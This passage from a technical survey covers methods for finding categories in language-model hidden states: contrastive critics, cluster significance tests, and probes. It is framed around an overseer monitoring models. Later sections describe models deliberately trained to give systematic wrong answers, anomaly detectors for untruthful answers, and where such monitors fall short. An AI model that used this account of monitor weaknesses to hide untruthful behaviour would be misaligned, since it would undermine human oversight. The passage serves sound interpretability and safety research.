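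To see what the logarithm changes, suppose the network has already separated A from B with full confidence, so $q$ is (1,0) for every item in A and (0,1) for every item in B. Given an item from A, it has to choose between its true partner, also from A, and one negative from B. The plain dot product scores them 1 and 0, so the softmax gives the true partner a probability of

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}=\frac{e}{e+1}\approx0.73$$

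The correct probability is 1, since an item from B is never the partner, but the network cannot raise the score further. With the logarithm, the scores are $\ln1=0$ and $\ln0=-\infty$, which give a probability of 1. These scores differ from the ideal ones only by the constant $\ln2$.

The same cap limits the lower bound that the loss gives on shared information. With many candidates, half from each category, the plain dot product gives a bound of $\ln\frac{2e}{e+1}\approx0.38$ nats, although the members of a pair share 0.69 nats. No critic with scores between 0 and 1 can give a bound above 1 nat, even when pairs share one of ten equally common categories and so share 2.30 nats.

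In this example the cap distorts the network's confidence but doesn't cause wrong groups, because the plain dot product still has its lowest loss at the correct split. Suppose an ambiguous item's partner comes from A 80% of the time, and let $a$ be the item's probability of belonging to A. With the log of the dot product, the best value of $a$ is 0.8. With the plain dot product, the softmax gives 80% only if $2a-1=\ln4\approx1.39$, which is impossible because $a$ is at most 1. Training therefore pushes $a$ to 1, and an overseer would see a confident assignment for an ambiguous item.

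A temperature $\tau$ divides every score before the softmax. The cap for the plain dot product becomes

$$\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+1}$$

which is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1. A low temperature thus removes the cap for practical purposes, but it distorts confidence in the other direction. At 0.1, the best $a$ for the ambiguous item is only 0.57. The log of the dot product gives a clear match a probability of 1 at any temperature, but its category probabilities are also correct only at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 it would put the ambiguous item at 0.53.

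Do and colleagues also tried two critics based on distance, the negative squared distance between the probability vectors and the negative Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The same calculation gives a cap for each.

| Critic | Score for a match | Score for a mismatch | Cap at temperature 1 | Cap at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | -0.69 | 0.67 | 0.999 |
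| Dot product | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Negative squared distance | 0 | -2 | 0.88 | above 0.99999 |
| Log of dot product | 0 | $-\infty$ | 1 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, collections of small photographs in 10 and 20 categories, the log of the dot product gave the most accurate clusters. The negative squared distance was slightly worse, and the other two critics were the worst. This order fits the caps at temperature 1, so the caps may explain it if the researchers used no temperature here. Another difference between the critics could also explain it. Both distance-based critics give their top score to any two identical vectors, even (0.5,0.5) and (0.5,0.5), while both versions of the dot product give higher scores when the vectors are also confident. Results on two image datasets aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

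The log of the dot product has zero gradient once the network assigns an item to one category with full confidence, even if the item's partner almost certainly belongs to another. A confident mistake can therefore become permanent. To reduce this risk, the researchers mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every probability vector, which lowers the probability in the two-category example from 1 to 0.99.

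Category probabilities also can't distinguish items within a category, and the network seems to need finer detail to find good categories. Adding a second contrastive loss during training, which compared ordinary feature vectors, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.9% to 79.9%.

### How many dimensions a separable critic needs

A separable critic describes each item by a fixed number of dimensions, and this number limits which scores it can produce. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, found that it can need more dimensions than the data have shared variables. A small case shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ be single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. Apart from terms that don't depend on $y$, the ideal score is

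$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\,xy-\frac{\rho^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\,y^2$$

One dimension can represent the product $xy$. The second term, which lowers the score of extreme candidates, requires another dimension because no single product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$ can represent both terms. With $K$ shared variables, the critic needs $K+1$ dimensions.

The experiments used synthetic data with 500 observed dimensions. For Gaussian data with four shared variables, the separable critic's information estimate stopped rising when the encodings had five dimensions. For a mixture of eight clusters with one shared variable, the estimate kept rising until the encodings had far more than one dimension. The hybrid critic's estimate levelled off at the true number of shared variables in both cases, because its small network can compute the extra terms from the encodings.

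Gulati and colleagues also read the number of shared variables from a single hybrid model with more dimensions than it needs. They measure how strongly the two encodings vary together along each direction. If the strengths are $\sigma_i$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

which is 4 for four equal strengths and stays close to 4 if the rest are tiny. On videos of a swinging pendulum, with past frames paired with future ones, the method gave 2 for a single pendulum and 4 for a double one, as physics predicts.

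Too few dimensions cause a different error. Abdelaleem and colleagues varied the critic's dimensions and the number of shared variables in 500-dimensional synthetic data, keeping the shared information at 4 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). With 10 shared variables, a separable critic with at least 10 dimensions recovered nearly all 4 bits, given enough data. With 100 variables, a critic with fewer than 100 dimensions failed, and one with enough dimensions still recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples. With 500 variables, no critic they tried gave a reliable estimate. Hidden states also have many dimensions, so a low estimate for them could mean either that little information is shared or that it is spread over too many weak directions.

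The number of dimensions can be smaller or larger than the number of categories. Eight categories fit in two dimensions if their vectors point in eight evenly spaced directions, but neighbouring vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and are harder to tell apart than they would be in seven dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired noisy images of handwritten digits so that the two images in each pair shared only the digit, and their estimate levelled off at 32 dimensions although there were ten digits.

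The information estimate itself came closer to the number of categories, at 3.13 bits, equivalent to $2^{3.13}\approx8.8$ equally common categories. For noisy photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the estimate levelled off at about 4 bits, or 16 equally common categories. The researchers attribute the gap to similarity among the categories. This method works only if the members of a pair share nothing except their category. Otherwise, the document fingerprints that Moon and colleagues found in hidden states would count as categories too.

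### Why a better estimate can leave a worse encoding

A more flexible critic can come closer to the ideal score. Tschannen and colleagues tested whether it also leads to more useful encodings, using images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, encoded the top and bottom separately, and trained the encoders to maximise the estimated information between the halves. They then measured how useful the encodings were by training a linear classifier, with labels, to recognise the digit from the encoding of the top half.

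One experiment compared a bilinear critic, a separable one, and a small network that read the two encodings together. InfoNCE came close to its maximum of $\ln N$ with all three. A second estimator, which doesn't have this ceiling, gave the highest and therefore most accurate bound with the network critic. But the encodings from the network critic barely beat raw pixels, which gave about 85% accuracy, while those from the other two critics were clearly better. The bilinear critic had the best encodings, even though it had the lowest bound on the second estimator.

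One reason is that mutual information measures what an encoding preserves, regardless of how it is arranged. The researchers demonstrated this with encoders that were always invertible, so the mutual information between the halves could not change. Training the encoders still improved the digit classifier. They also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification difficult, and a linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels, although no information had been lost. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file contains the whole picture, but a linear classifier can hardly use it.

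A flexible critic can probably undo such a scrambled arrangement, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to avoid it. With a dot product, the encodings of items that belong together have to point in similar directions, which k-means and linear probes also rely on. Tschannen and colleagues therefore suggest that contrastive training works more by learning a useful distance than by maximising information. Their test favours simple critics to some extent, because it applies a linear classifier to the encodings. This is the relevant test for an overseer who intends to use a linear probe, but a more powerful classifier might recover more from the encodings trained with the network critic.

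The researchers also trained two kinds of encoder to reach the same estimated information. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, gave clearly better encodings than fully connected ones, although the two did about equally well when trained with labels. Similarly, in clustering experiments on CIFAR-20, Do and colleagues found that using more negatives let the network capture more information, but the accuracy of the clusters showed no relation to the number of negatives.

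These results also bear on the hybrid critic, because the network critic that Tschannen and colleagues tested has the same structure, a small network that takes two separate encodings as input. Gulati and colleagues showed that this structure can count shared variables correctly, but its encodings could still be hard to read. They didn't test whether categories could be read from them.

### Measuring information in text

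Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, compared critics on images and text for which they knew the true mutual information. They formed pairs that shared only a label, so the mutual information equalled the label's entropy. With two equally common labels, that is 1 bit, and joining ten independent examples into one item gives 10 bits. The text was film reviews, represented as sentence vectors from the language model BERT.

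The joint critic gave reliable estimates on images, text and Gaussian data. The separable critic's estimates were good on images and text but often varied widely on Gaussian data, and the bilinear critic's were notably inaccurate on images and text. Making the joint critic deeper didn't help. For text pairs that shared 2 bits, its mean squared error stayed between 0.150 and 0.173 with one to five layers.

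The bilinear critic was thus the worst of the three here but the best in the experiment on half-images. This study measured how accurately a critic estimates shared information, while the half-image experiment measured how well a linear classifier can read the encodings trained with it. This gives an overseer reason to use a joint critic to estimate how much two sets of hidden states have in common, and to start with a simpler critic when looking for categories.

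The film-review test is the closest to finding categories in a language model's hidden states, since the other experiments used images, videos or synthetic data. But it is an easy case, because Lee and Rhee first fine-tuned BERT on the labels, which let a simple classifier identify the sentiment almost perfectly. Hidden states from a model without this fine-tuning may not separate the wanted category as cleanly.

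Their estimates of information in an image network trained on digits were lower for early layers than for late ones. The true values can't follow that pattern, because later layers compute their states from earlier ones and cannot add information about the input. An overseer who compared layers by these estimates could therefore conclude that a layer lacks the category when in fact the critic failed.

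## Testing whether categories are separate and stable

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even from data that contain none. Suppose the data are single numbers that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two-means, which is k-means with two groups, cuts this curve at the mean, where the data are densest. The numbers above the cut average $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and those below it average -0.80, so the share of the variance left within the groups is

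$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx0.36$$

The mean silhouette is about 0.55, which looks like a fair separation although there is no gap anywhere in the data.

The split is also stable. If the first cut falls at 1, the values above it average 1.53 and those below it average -0.29, so the next cut falls at the midpoint of these averages, 0.62. The next two cuts fall at 0.39 and 0.25, and later cuts keep approaching 0. With enough data, every seed therefore gives almost the same partition, and the adjusted Rand index between runs is close to 1.

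Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, extend the calculation to normal distributions with many dimensions. If $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the first principal component and $\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the total variance, the best two-way split leaves a share of

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If half the variance of a single Gaussian cloud lies along one direction, splitting the cloud in two across that direction leaves 68% of the variance within the halves. If ten directions have equal variance, 94% remains, and the split is no longer stable because a cut across any of the ten is equally good. A single cloud of hidden states can therefore pass the tests for both separation and stability if one direction dominates it, and a prominent feature is enough to create such a direction.

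### Choosing a fair null model

To interpret a score, we need to know what the same method scores on data without groups. SigClust, the test that Huang and colleagues set out to improve, does this for two-means. It first computes the share of variance that two-means leaves in the real data. It then estimates the variance along each principal component, simulates many datasets of the same size from one normal distribution with those variances, and runs two-means again on each. If $m$ of $N$ simulated datasets score at least as well as the real one, a common estimate of the p-value is

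$$p=\frac{1+m}{N+1}$$

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) uses the same approach for hierarchical clustering.

Rejecting this null model shows only that the data don't come from a single normal distribution. Numbers spread evenly over an interval have no groups, but splitting them with two-means leaves 25% of their variance within the clusters, compared with 36% for a normal distribution, so the test would reject the null model given a large enough sample. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes comparing the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be normal.

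Another option is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the items. This preserves each coordinate's distribution, including any skew, but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The test can then be too easy to pass. For example, if two normal coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, two-means clustering leaves 40% of the variance within clusters in the original data and 68% after shuffling, so a single elongated cloud looks far more clustered than the null data. Shuffling can also make the test too hard to pass. If a coordinate has two peaks because the items form two groups, it keeps both peaks after shuffling, so the null data contain groups too.

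*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) shows how much the choice of null model matters. It used HDBSCAN to divide 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, into three groups, then ran the same procedure on 1,000 normal and 1,000 shuffled datasets. The real groups had a silhouette of 0.062, while the shuffled datasets averaged 0.259. The real data did beat the normal null model, though only weakly. The paper attributes this to the individual features, many of which were skewed and often zero, rather than to joint structure. Hidden states can also have very uneven coordinates, so an overseer should try more than one null model.

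The simulated data need to go through every step the real data did, including scaling, dimension reduction and the search for the number of groups, since any of these can raise the score. Huang and colleagues show that when there are fewer states than dimensions, the sample overstates the largest variances, which makes the null data look too clustered and can hide real groups. SigClust's original correction could instead produce many false discoveries when one direction had far more variance than the rest.

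Null data can also differ from the real data in something other than the property being tested. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, partly because answers to the same prompt were much more alike than answers to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that shared a prompt but expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded the original paper's threshold of 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from answering the same prompt, though not all of it, since the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The comparison used embeddings of finished texts, but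 hidden states recorded under one prompt template also share much that is unrelated to the category.

### Choosing the number of groups

The same dispute shows how much the number of groups depends on the method. Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 models on 12 topics and reanalysed 2,150 of Jiang and colleagues' answers about time. They chose the number of groups in three ways: fitting a mixture of groups on a sphere, with a penalty for each extra group; running HDBSCAN; and linking each answer to its nearest neighbours, then looking for a jump in the eigenvalues of the resulting network.

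| Method | Groups per topic, new answers | Groups, original answers about time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with a penalty (128 dimensions) | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Jump in eigenvalues | 4–23 | 4 |

All three methods reject the claim of two clusters, but their other results mostly differ. The original claim relied on a two-dimensional plot, and in the new data the first two principal components accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance.

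A language model sorted the 750 new metaphors about time by content and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of groups, $e^H$, summarises such shares, where $H$ is their entropy. Two equally common groups give exactly 2. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, although 85.1% were rivers and the rest were divided among many small groups. An effective number near 2 can therefore come from one large group and many small ones.

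The silhouette score is a popular way to choose the number of groups, but it is undefined for a single group because it compares each item's own group with another. A search for the highest score therefore always returns at least two groups, even when the data has no separate groups. If the highest score falls at the edge of the range searched, a number outside that range might score higher.

Stability can also be used to choose the number of groups, $k$. The usual procedure, described by von Luxburg (2010) in *Clustering stability*, is to cluster many altered versions of the data for each value of $k$, measure how much the partitions disagree, and keep the $k$ with the least disagreement. Disagreement tends to grow with $k$ even when the data have no groups, so some researchers divide it by the disagreement on null data. If there are two well-separated groups and k-means looks for three,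 it splits the first group in about half the runs and the second in the other half. Looking for too many groups therefore tends to make the results unstable, but looking for too few often doesn't, because k-means can merge the same neighbouring groups every time. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) concludes that stability often finds the true number when the groups are well separated and the starting centres are suitable. An overseer usually doesn't know whether the groups are well separated.

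### Rerunning under new conditions

Changing only the seed tests whether the algorithm reaches the same solution each time on one dataset. A more demanding test is to cluster two separate samples, use each set of centres to assign every item to its nearest centre, and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two assignments. Other common ways to alter the data are to remove some items, add noise, or project the data onto random directions. The clusterings will agree after a small change whatever the data look like, but a large change can destroy real groups. Von Luxburg notes that the right balance is hard to determine.

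Even agreement across samples is limited evidence. If k-means always found the partition with the lowest total squared distance, then with unlimited data it would be perfectly stable whenever there was only one such partition, whether or not $k$ was right. Ties occur mainly when the data are symmetric, which real data rarely are. Von Luxburg calls this "distressing", though she adds that real k-means can stop at worse partitions, which makes its instability more informative. High instability suggests that the boundaries run through dense regions, but stability doesn't show that they avoid them, since the stable cut of the bell curve runs through its densest point.

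The adjusted Rand index can directly compare the categories found at different layers, because the same inputs produce a state at each layer. Neighbouring layers are not independent tests, however, since each layer in most language models adds to the state below it. The category of reasoning assigned to a prompt should stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased but change when the prompt requires different reasoning, so a good test includes both kinds of change.

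### Emotions in seven models

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) applies several of these tests to emotion categories. The researchers gave 36,308 Reddit comments to seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Human annotators had labeled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. The prompt asked the model to identify the emotion. The researchers then took the hidden state at the last position of each prompt, scaled it to length 1, and clustered the states with k-means.

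The researchers tried every number of groups from 2 to 35, and the silhouette was highest at two in all seven models. The two groups largely separated positive from negative comments. To measure this, they left out neutral and ambiguous comments, matched the groups to positive and negative in whichever way fit better, and averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of comment. This balanced accuracy was 78% to 84%, where guessing would give about 50%. The adjusted Rand index across three seeds ranged from 0.69 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.99 in Gemma-2-2B, so the split was much more stable in some models than in others.

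With 28 groups, the match with the human labels was weak. At each model's best layer, adjusted mutual information was 0.17 to 0.21, where a perfect match scores 1. Comments with different labels were more likely to share a group if their emotions were related. Two comments with the same label fell into the same group 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for different emotions from one broad family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for emotions from different families. When the researchers switched to agglomerative clustering with another distance measure, the difference between related and unrelated emotions became much less consistent.

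The states still contained the finer distinctions. Iyer and colleagues trained linear probes with labels and scored them by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Labels | Macro F1 of linear probes | Groups needed for 95% of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 0.36–0.40 | 13–17 |
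| 7 emotion families | 0.51–0.56 | 3–6 |
| 4 kinds of sentiment | 0.62–0.65 | 2–4 |

A score of 0.36 is far from perfect, but always answering "neutral" would score about 0.02 on the 28 labels. The models scored at most 0.29 when they chose from the list of emotions, so a trained probe could detect distinctions that were often missing from the models' answers.

The states also vary in more ways than from positive to negative. The researchers averaged the states for each label and computed the effective number of directions in which the 28 averages differ, again using $e^H$ but with shares of variance in place of shares of items. The result was roughly 8 to 12 out of a possible 27. Sampling noise may account for part of this, because the average for grief came from only 39 comments.

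Weak clusters don't show that information is absent. K-means groups states by their most prominent differences, but a probe trained on labels can detect a small, consistent shift in a single direction. An overseer who finds no cluster for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

The two-group result also does not show that the models have two separate kinds of emotional state. A single cloud of points stretched from negative to positive would also give a stable split that tracked sentiment. Iyer and colleagues did not refit k-means to structureless data to rule this out. They acknowledge that the finer emotions may form a continuous or hierarchical space that k-means captures badly.

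The results also depend on how the researchers obtained the states. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the request to identify the emotion lowered the best adjusted mutual information for the 28 labels from 0.171 to 0.106. Keeping the request but averaging the states over the comment's tokens lowered it to 0.045. Part of the emotional structure may come from asking about emotion. The uneven labels could also affect the results, since 35% of the comments were neutral.

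### Approaches to mathematics problems

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' internal activity while working on mathematics problems groups by topic, such as algebra, or by approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. Eight models each solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers then ran each model again over its own solutions and recorded, for each part of the network, the size of its activations and a measure combining that size with how strongly the loss depended on the part's weights. They reduced these numbers to 20 dimensions and ran k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source.

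The mean silhouette was 0.204 (range 0.123 to 0.323). For each combination, the researchers scored 200 random partitions of the same data with the same group sizes. The k-means partition scored higher than all 200 in all 40 cases, so each p-value was $1/201$.

This is a weak test because k-means looks for groups of nearby items, while random partitions ignore distance. Shuffling items among groups makes the groups overlap almost completely, so their silhouette is near zero or below. K-means on the bell curve would beat 200 random partitions just as easily, with a silhouette of about 0.55. The test rules out group sizes alone as the explanation for the score, but it doesn't show whether k-means would score as well on a single cloud.

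Repeating the analysis on simulated data without groups would answer that question. For each combination, one could simulate data with the same covariance, apply the same scaling and dimension reduction, search for the best number of groups, and record the silhouette. If the simulated data averaged 0.19, the real score of 0.204 would mostly reflect the overall shape of the data. If they averaged 0.05, the real score would be much stronger evidence of groups. The bell curve's 0.55 can't replace this comparison because the silhouette expected without groups depends on how many directions the data vary in.

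The number of groups is also uncertain. Goudarzi and colleagues chose it by silhouette score, but tried only 5 to 12 groups. For Hendrycks MATH, a set of competition problems, they chose the minimum of 5 for all eight models, and the averages for the other four sources were between 5.25 and 6.75. The best number might often have been below 5.

Two further results show that beating a random comparison is weak evidence of separate categories. The researchers ran the same procedure on the wording of the solutions, and those groups also passed the random-partition test. Yet 82% of the text groups consisted mainly of one topic, compared with 37% of the activation groups, so the same solutions supported two very different partitions, each better than chance. The researchers also showed two language models the five solutions nearest each group's centre. The models found a specific shared approach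 in 82% and 77% of the groups, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets drawn at random from other groups. But five close neighbours will resemble one another even in a continuous cloud with no separate groups. A fairer control would be the five solutions nearest to a randomly chosen one.

The test with changed prompts is more persuasive. The researchers paraphrased 50 problems and also asked for particular approaches to each one. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's group, compared with 48% in Mistral-7B. For 60% to 96% of problems, the requested approaches landed in at least two groups, which the researchers counted as a shift.

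These two rates are not directly comparable, because three prompts have more chances to disagree than two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% of the paraphrases changed group. If each pair of the three approach prompts also differed 28% of the time, between 28% and 42% of problems would count as shifted. The actual figure was 64%, so asking for a different approach seems to change the group more often than rewording does. However, the researchers fitted new groups to the prompts in this test, so the result supports the procedure more than the particular groups found in the 3,800 problems.

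### Continuous and curved representations

Some properties that models represent have no natural boundaries. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers averaged its hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced only the part of the hidden state in this six-dimensional space with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line, so it uses this representation.

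A learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, described the curve with ten entries. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. At most character counts, two entries were active at once. An overseer could read the entries as ten categories of line length. Similar entries appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the categories are reproducible even though the quantity is continuous. Dividing the curve into ten ranges is a convention, and two states on either side of a boundary may be more alike than two states within a range.

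Curves and surfaces of this kind are common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports them for properties such as temperature and colour, and shows that the model's output changes smoothly as the state moves along them. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), embeddings of colours and of dates form rough loops that follow the colour wheel and the calendar. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved representations of the mean and spread a model attributes to a distribution. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from most of the open models they tested, which had around 100 billion parameters. The median error was 12° to 21° in the best cases.

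K-means can easily make a curve look like a set of separate groups. If states lie evenly around a circle, dividing them into seven equal arcs leaves only 6.5% of the variance within the arcs. Repeating the clustering on different samples can help detect this, because an even circle has no preferred starting point and the arcs would fall in different places each time. But if the states are denser on one part of the circle, the arcs can fall in the same places each time even though there are no gaps between them.

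A shape that looks smooth can also consist of separate groups. The average states for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and earlier researchers suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, by moving the state around the circle in equal steps. When they did this at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. At a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, so whether the days appear separate depends partly on the layer where the state is moved.

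They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy", whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the state halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In 32,799 passages of web text ending in the name of a day, the states formed seven clusters with mostly empty space between them.

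The result for web text is less surprising than it may seem, because the researchers read the state at the name itself, and seven different words would tend to produce seven clusters anyway. Their test of uncertainty avoids this problem because they read the state at the final full stop of sentences they wrote, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the balance between the two days changed, the state mostly moved towards or away from the centre of the circle along the direction of a single day, rather than around the circle from one day to the other.

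## Testing what categories mean and whether they help an overseer

A group can be stable and well separated but still mean nothing to the person who has to use it. The quickest way to check its meaning is to show a judge some of its members and ask whether they visibly belong together.

### Telling real groups from decoys

The study that applied recursive k-means to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a test of this kind. Each trial had two sets of 20 short texts, with one token marked in each text. The real set held the 20 texts that best matched one group's centre, and the decoy set held one text from each of 20 other groups. A language model had to pick the real set, which it would do half the time by guessing. It picked correctly about 97% of the time, and did almost as well with 64 groups as with 2,048.

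The result shows that the most typical members of a group share something a reader can notice. But the test is easy to pass, because the texts in the decoy set have nothing in common. If the marked token in all 20 real texts is "in", the judge can pick the set without knowing why the group contains this use of "in" and not another. Both halves of the verb group would probably pass too, although the algorithm put "is" and "was" in both.

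A harder decoy would mix texts from the two halves of one split. If the judge couldn't tell this mixture apart from texts from only one half, the boundary between the halves would have no visible meaning. Another useful decoy would be the 20 texts nearest to a randomly chosen state, as with the mathematics solutions.

The same judge picked the real set only 79% of the time when the sets came from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. This comparison favours k-means because, with 64 groups, each group's 20 texts came from about 161,000 candidates. An autoencoder entry had about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 texts included many that barely activated it. Drawing the texts at random from each category would be fairer and would also test the ordinary members that an overseer is most likely to see.

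The name of a group can be tested more strictly than the group itself, because the name predicts which new texts belong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that tests names for autoencoder entries. It writes 12 texts that should activate the entry if the name is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs the model on all of them, and revises the name where the predictions fail. The first name for one entry described expressions of knowledge about technology, but after testing, the agent settled on informal French phrasing. For another entry, names about equations and about medical research did almost equally well, so the agent reported both.

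A revised name scored best for 79% of entries with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original name was compared with up to four revised ones, and if all five were equally good, a revised name would score best 80% of the time. So the figures don't show that a typical revision improves on the first name, although having more names to choose from can still help, as it did with the French entry.

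### Testing against known answers

When a method's groups disagree with human annotations, as they did for the grid-navigating agent's sentences, either the groups or the annotations could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by using data whose categories they already know.

Languages are a useful test case because it is easy to check whether a feature responds to Spanish. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando recorded autoencoder activations for prompts in several languages, linked each prompt to its nearest neighbours, and looked for densely linked groups. This recovered the languages more reliably than standard clustering did. For each group, their system then searched for features that were more active inside the group than outside it. A language model screened these candidates and kept between 0.2% and 4% of them. The remaining features were significantly more active on prompts in their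 own language. The same procedure also found features for computer code, mathematics and harmful content.

Languages are also an easy case, because they use different words. The researchers tested the language entries at layer 0, where a hidden state still largely reflects the token itself. They also chose entries that distinguished the groups, so we should expect at least a significant difference between them. A better test used a small model with few connections, in which earlier researchers had traced by hand the neurons that handle Python syntax. The system found the same neurons. Its search for entries still requires prompts with group labels, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully label-free discovery to future work.

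Planting an answer in the model allows a test closer to an overseer's problem. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues did this with 96 "quirky" models, made by combining eight base models with 12 datasets. The models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice but made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. These errors followed plausible rules. On addition problems, for instance, the models accepted a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

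In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and then tested whether they could identify the right answers to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's errors and 1 is the performance of a probe trained on Alice's correct answers.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
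| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 0.75 | not tested |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| First component of pair differences | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The label-free probes recovered about half the gap, so the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Label-free probes are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can answer, but training on those questions made both probes worse here. Perhaps the mixed data contained a prominent difference between Alice's prompts and Bob's, and the probes learned that difference. The results were also fragile. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for Mistral-7B, the CCS score fell from 0.67 to -0.01.

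Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without any examples of them. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into one vector $x$, and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors over Alice's easy questions. The anomaly score of a new question is its distance from that reference set,

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

which counts a deviation for more in directions where the reference set varies little. The researchers then measured how often a random hard question of Bob's scored higher than a random hard question of Alice's. The averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, with the label-free probes at the bottom of the range. The method therefore needs no untruthful examples, but it does need trusted ones, and the best versions also used labels to train the probes.

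The detector might have been responding only to the name "Bob", which never appears in the reference set. Some evidence against this is that scores were clearly lower on the three datasets where the two versions of the model behaved much alike, even though the difference in names was present in every dataset. Testing a third character who answers truthfully would check this more directly.

Even a score of 0.95 would leave an overseer with many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are untruthful, and the anomaly scores of truthful and untruthful answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches eight of the ten would also flag about 68 truthful answers, so only about one in ten flagged answers would be untruthful. That threshold is also hard to choose, because the reference set contains only easy questions and truthful answers to hard questions may also look unusual.

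Later work has tested harder cases. Canavan and colleagues tried their probes on models with no planted errors, where even the probe trained on easy labelled questions sometimes followed political leaning instead of accuracy. Other researchers planted a hidden motive instead of a simple error, and audits of that model are discussed below. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which narrow fine-tuning left strong traces in a model's hidden states. A method may detect a planted problem easily from such traces and still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

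### What an intervention can prove

Finding a planted answer shows that the information is present in the model's hidden state, but the model may not be using it. Researchers test whether it is by changing the hidden state along the category's direction and checking whether the model behaves differently.

Suppose a model's decision depends on $w\cdot h$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the state, where $d$ has length 1, changes this quantity by

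$$\alpha\,(w\cdot d)$$

so any direction that isn't at right angles to $w$ will change the decision if the push is large enough. On ordinary inputs, the direction contributes $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot h)$, which can't explain any difference in behaviour unless the states differ along $d$.

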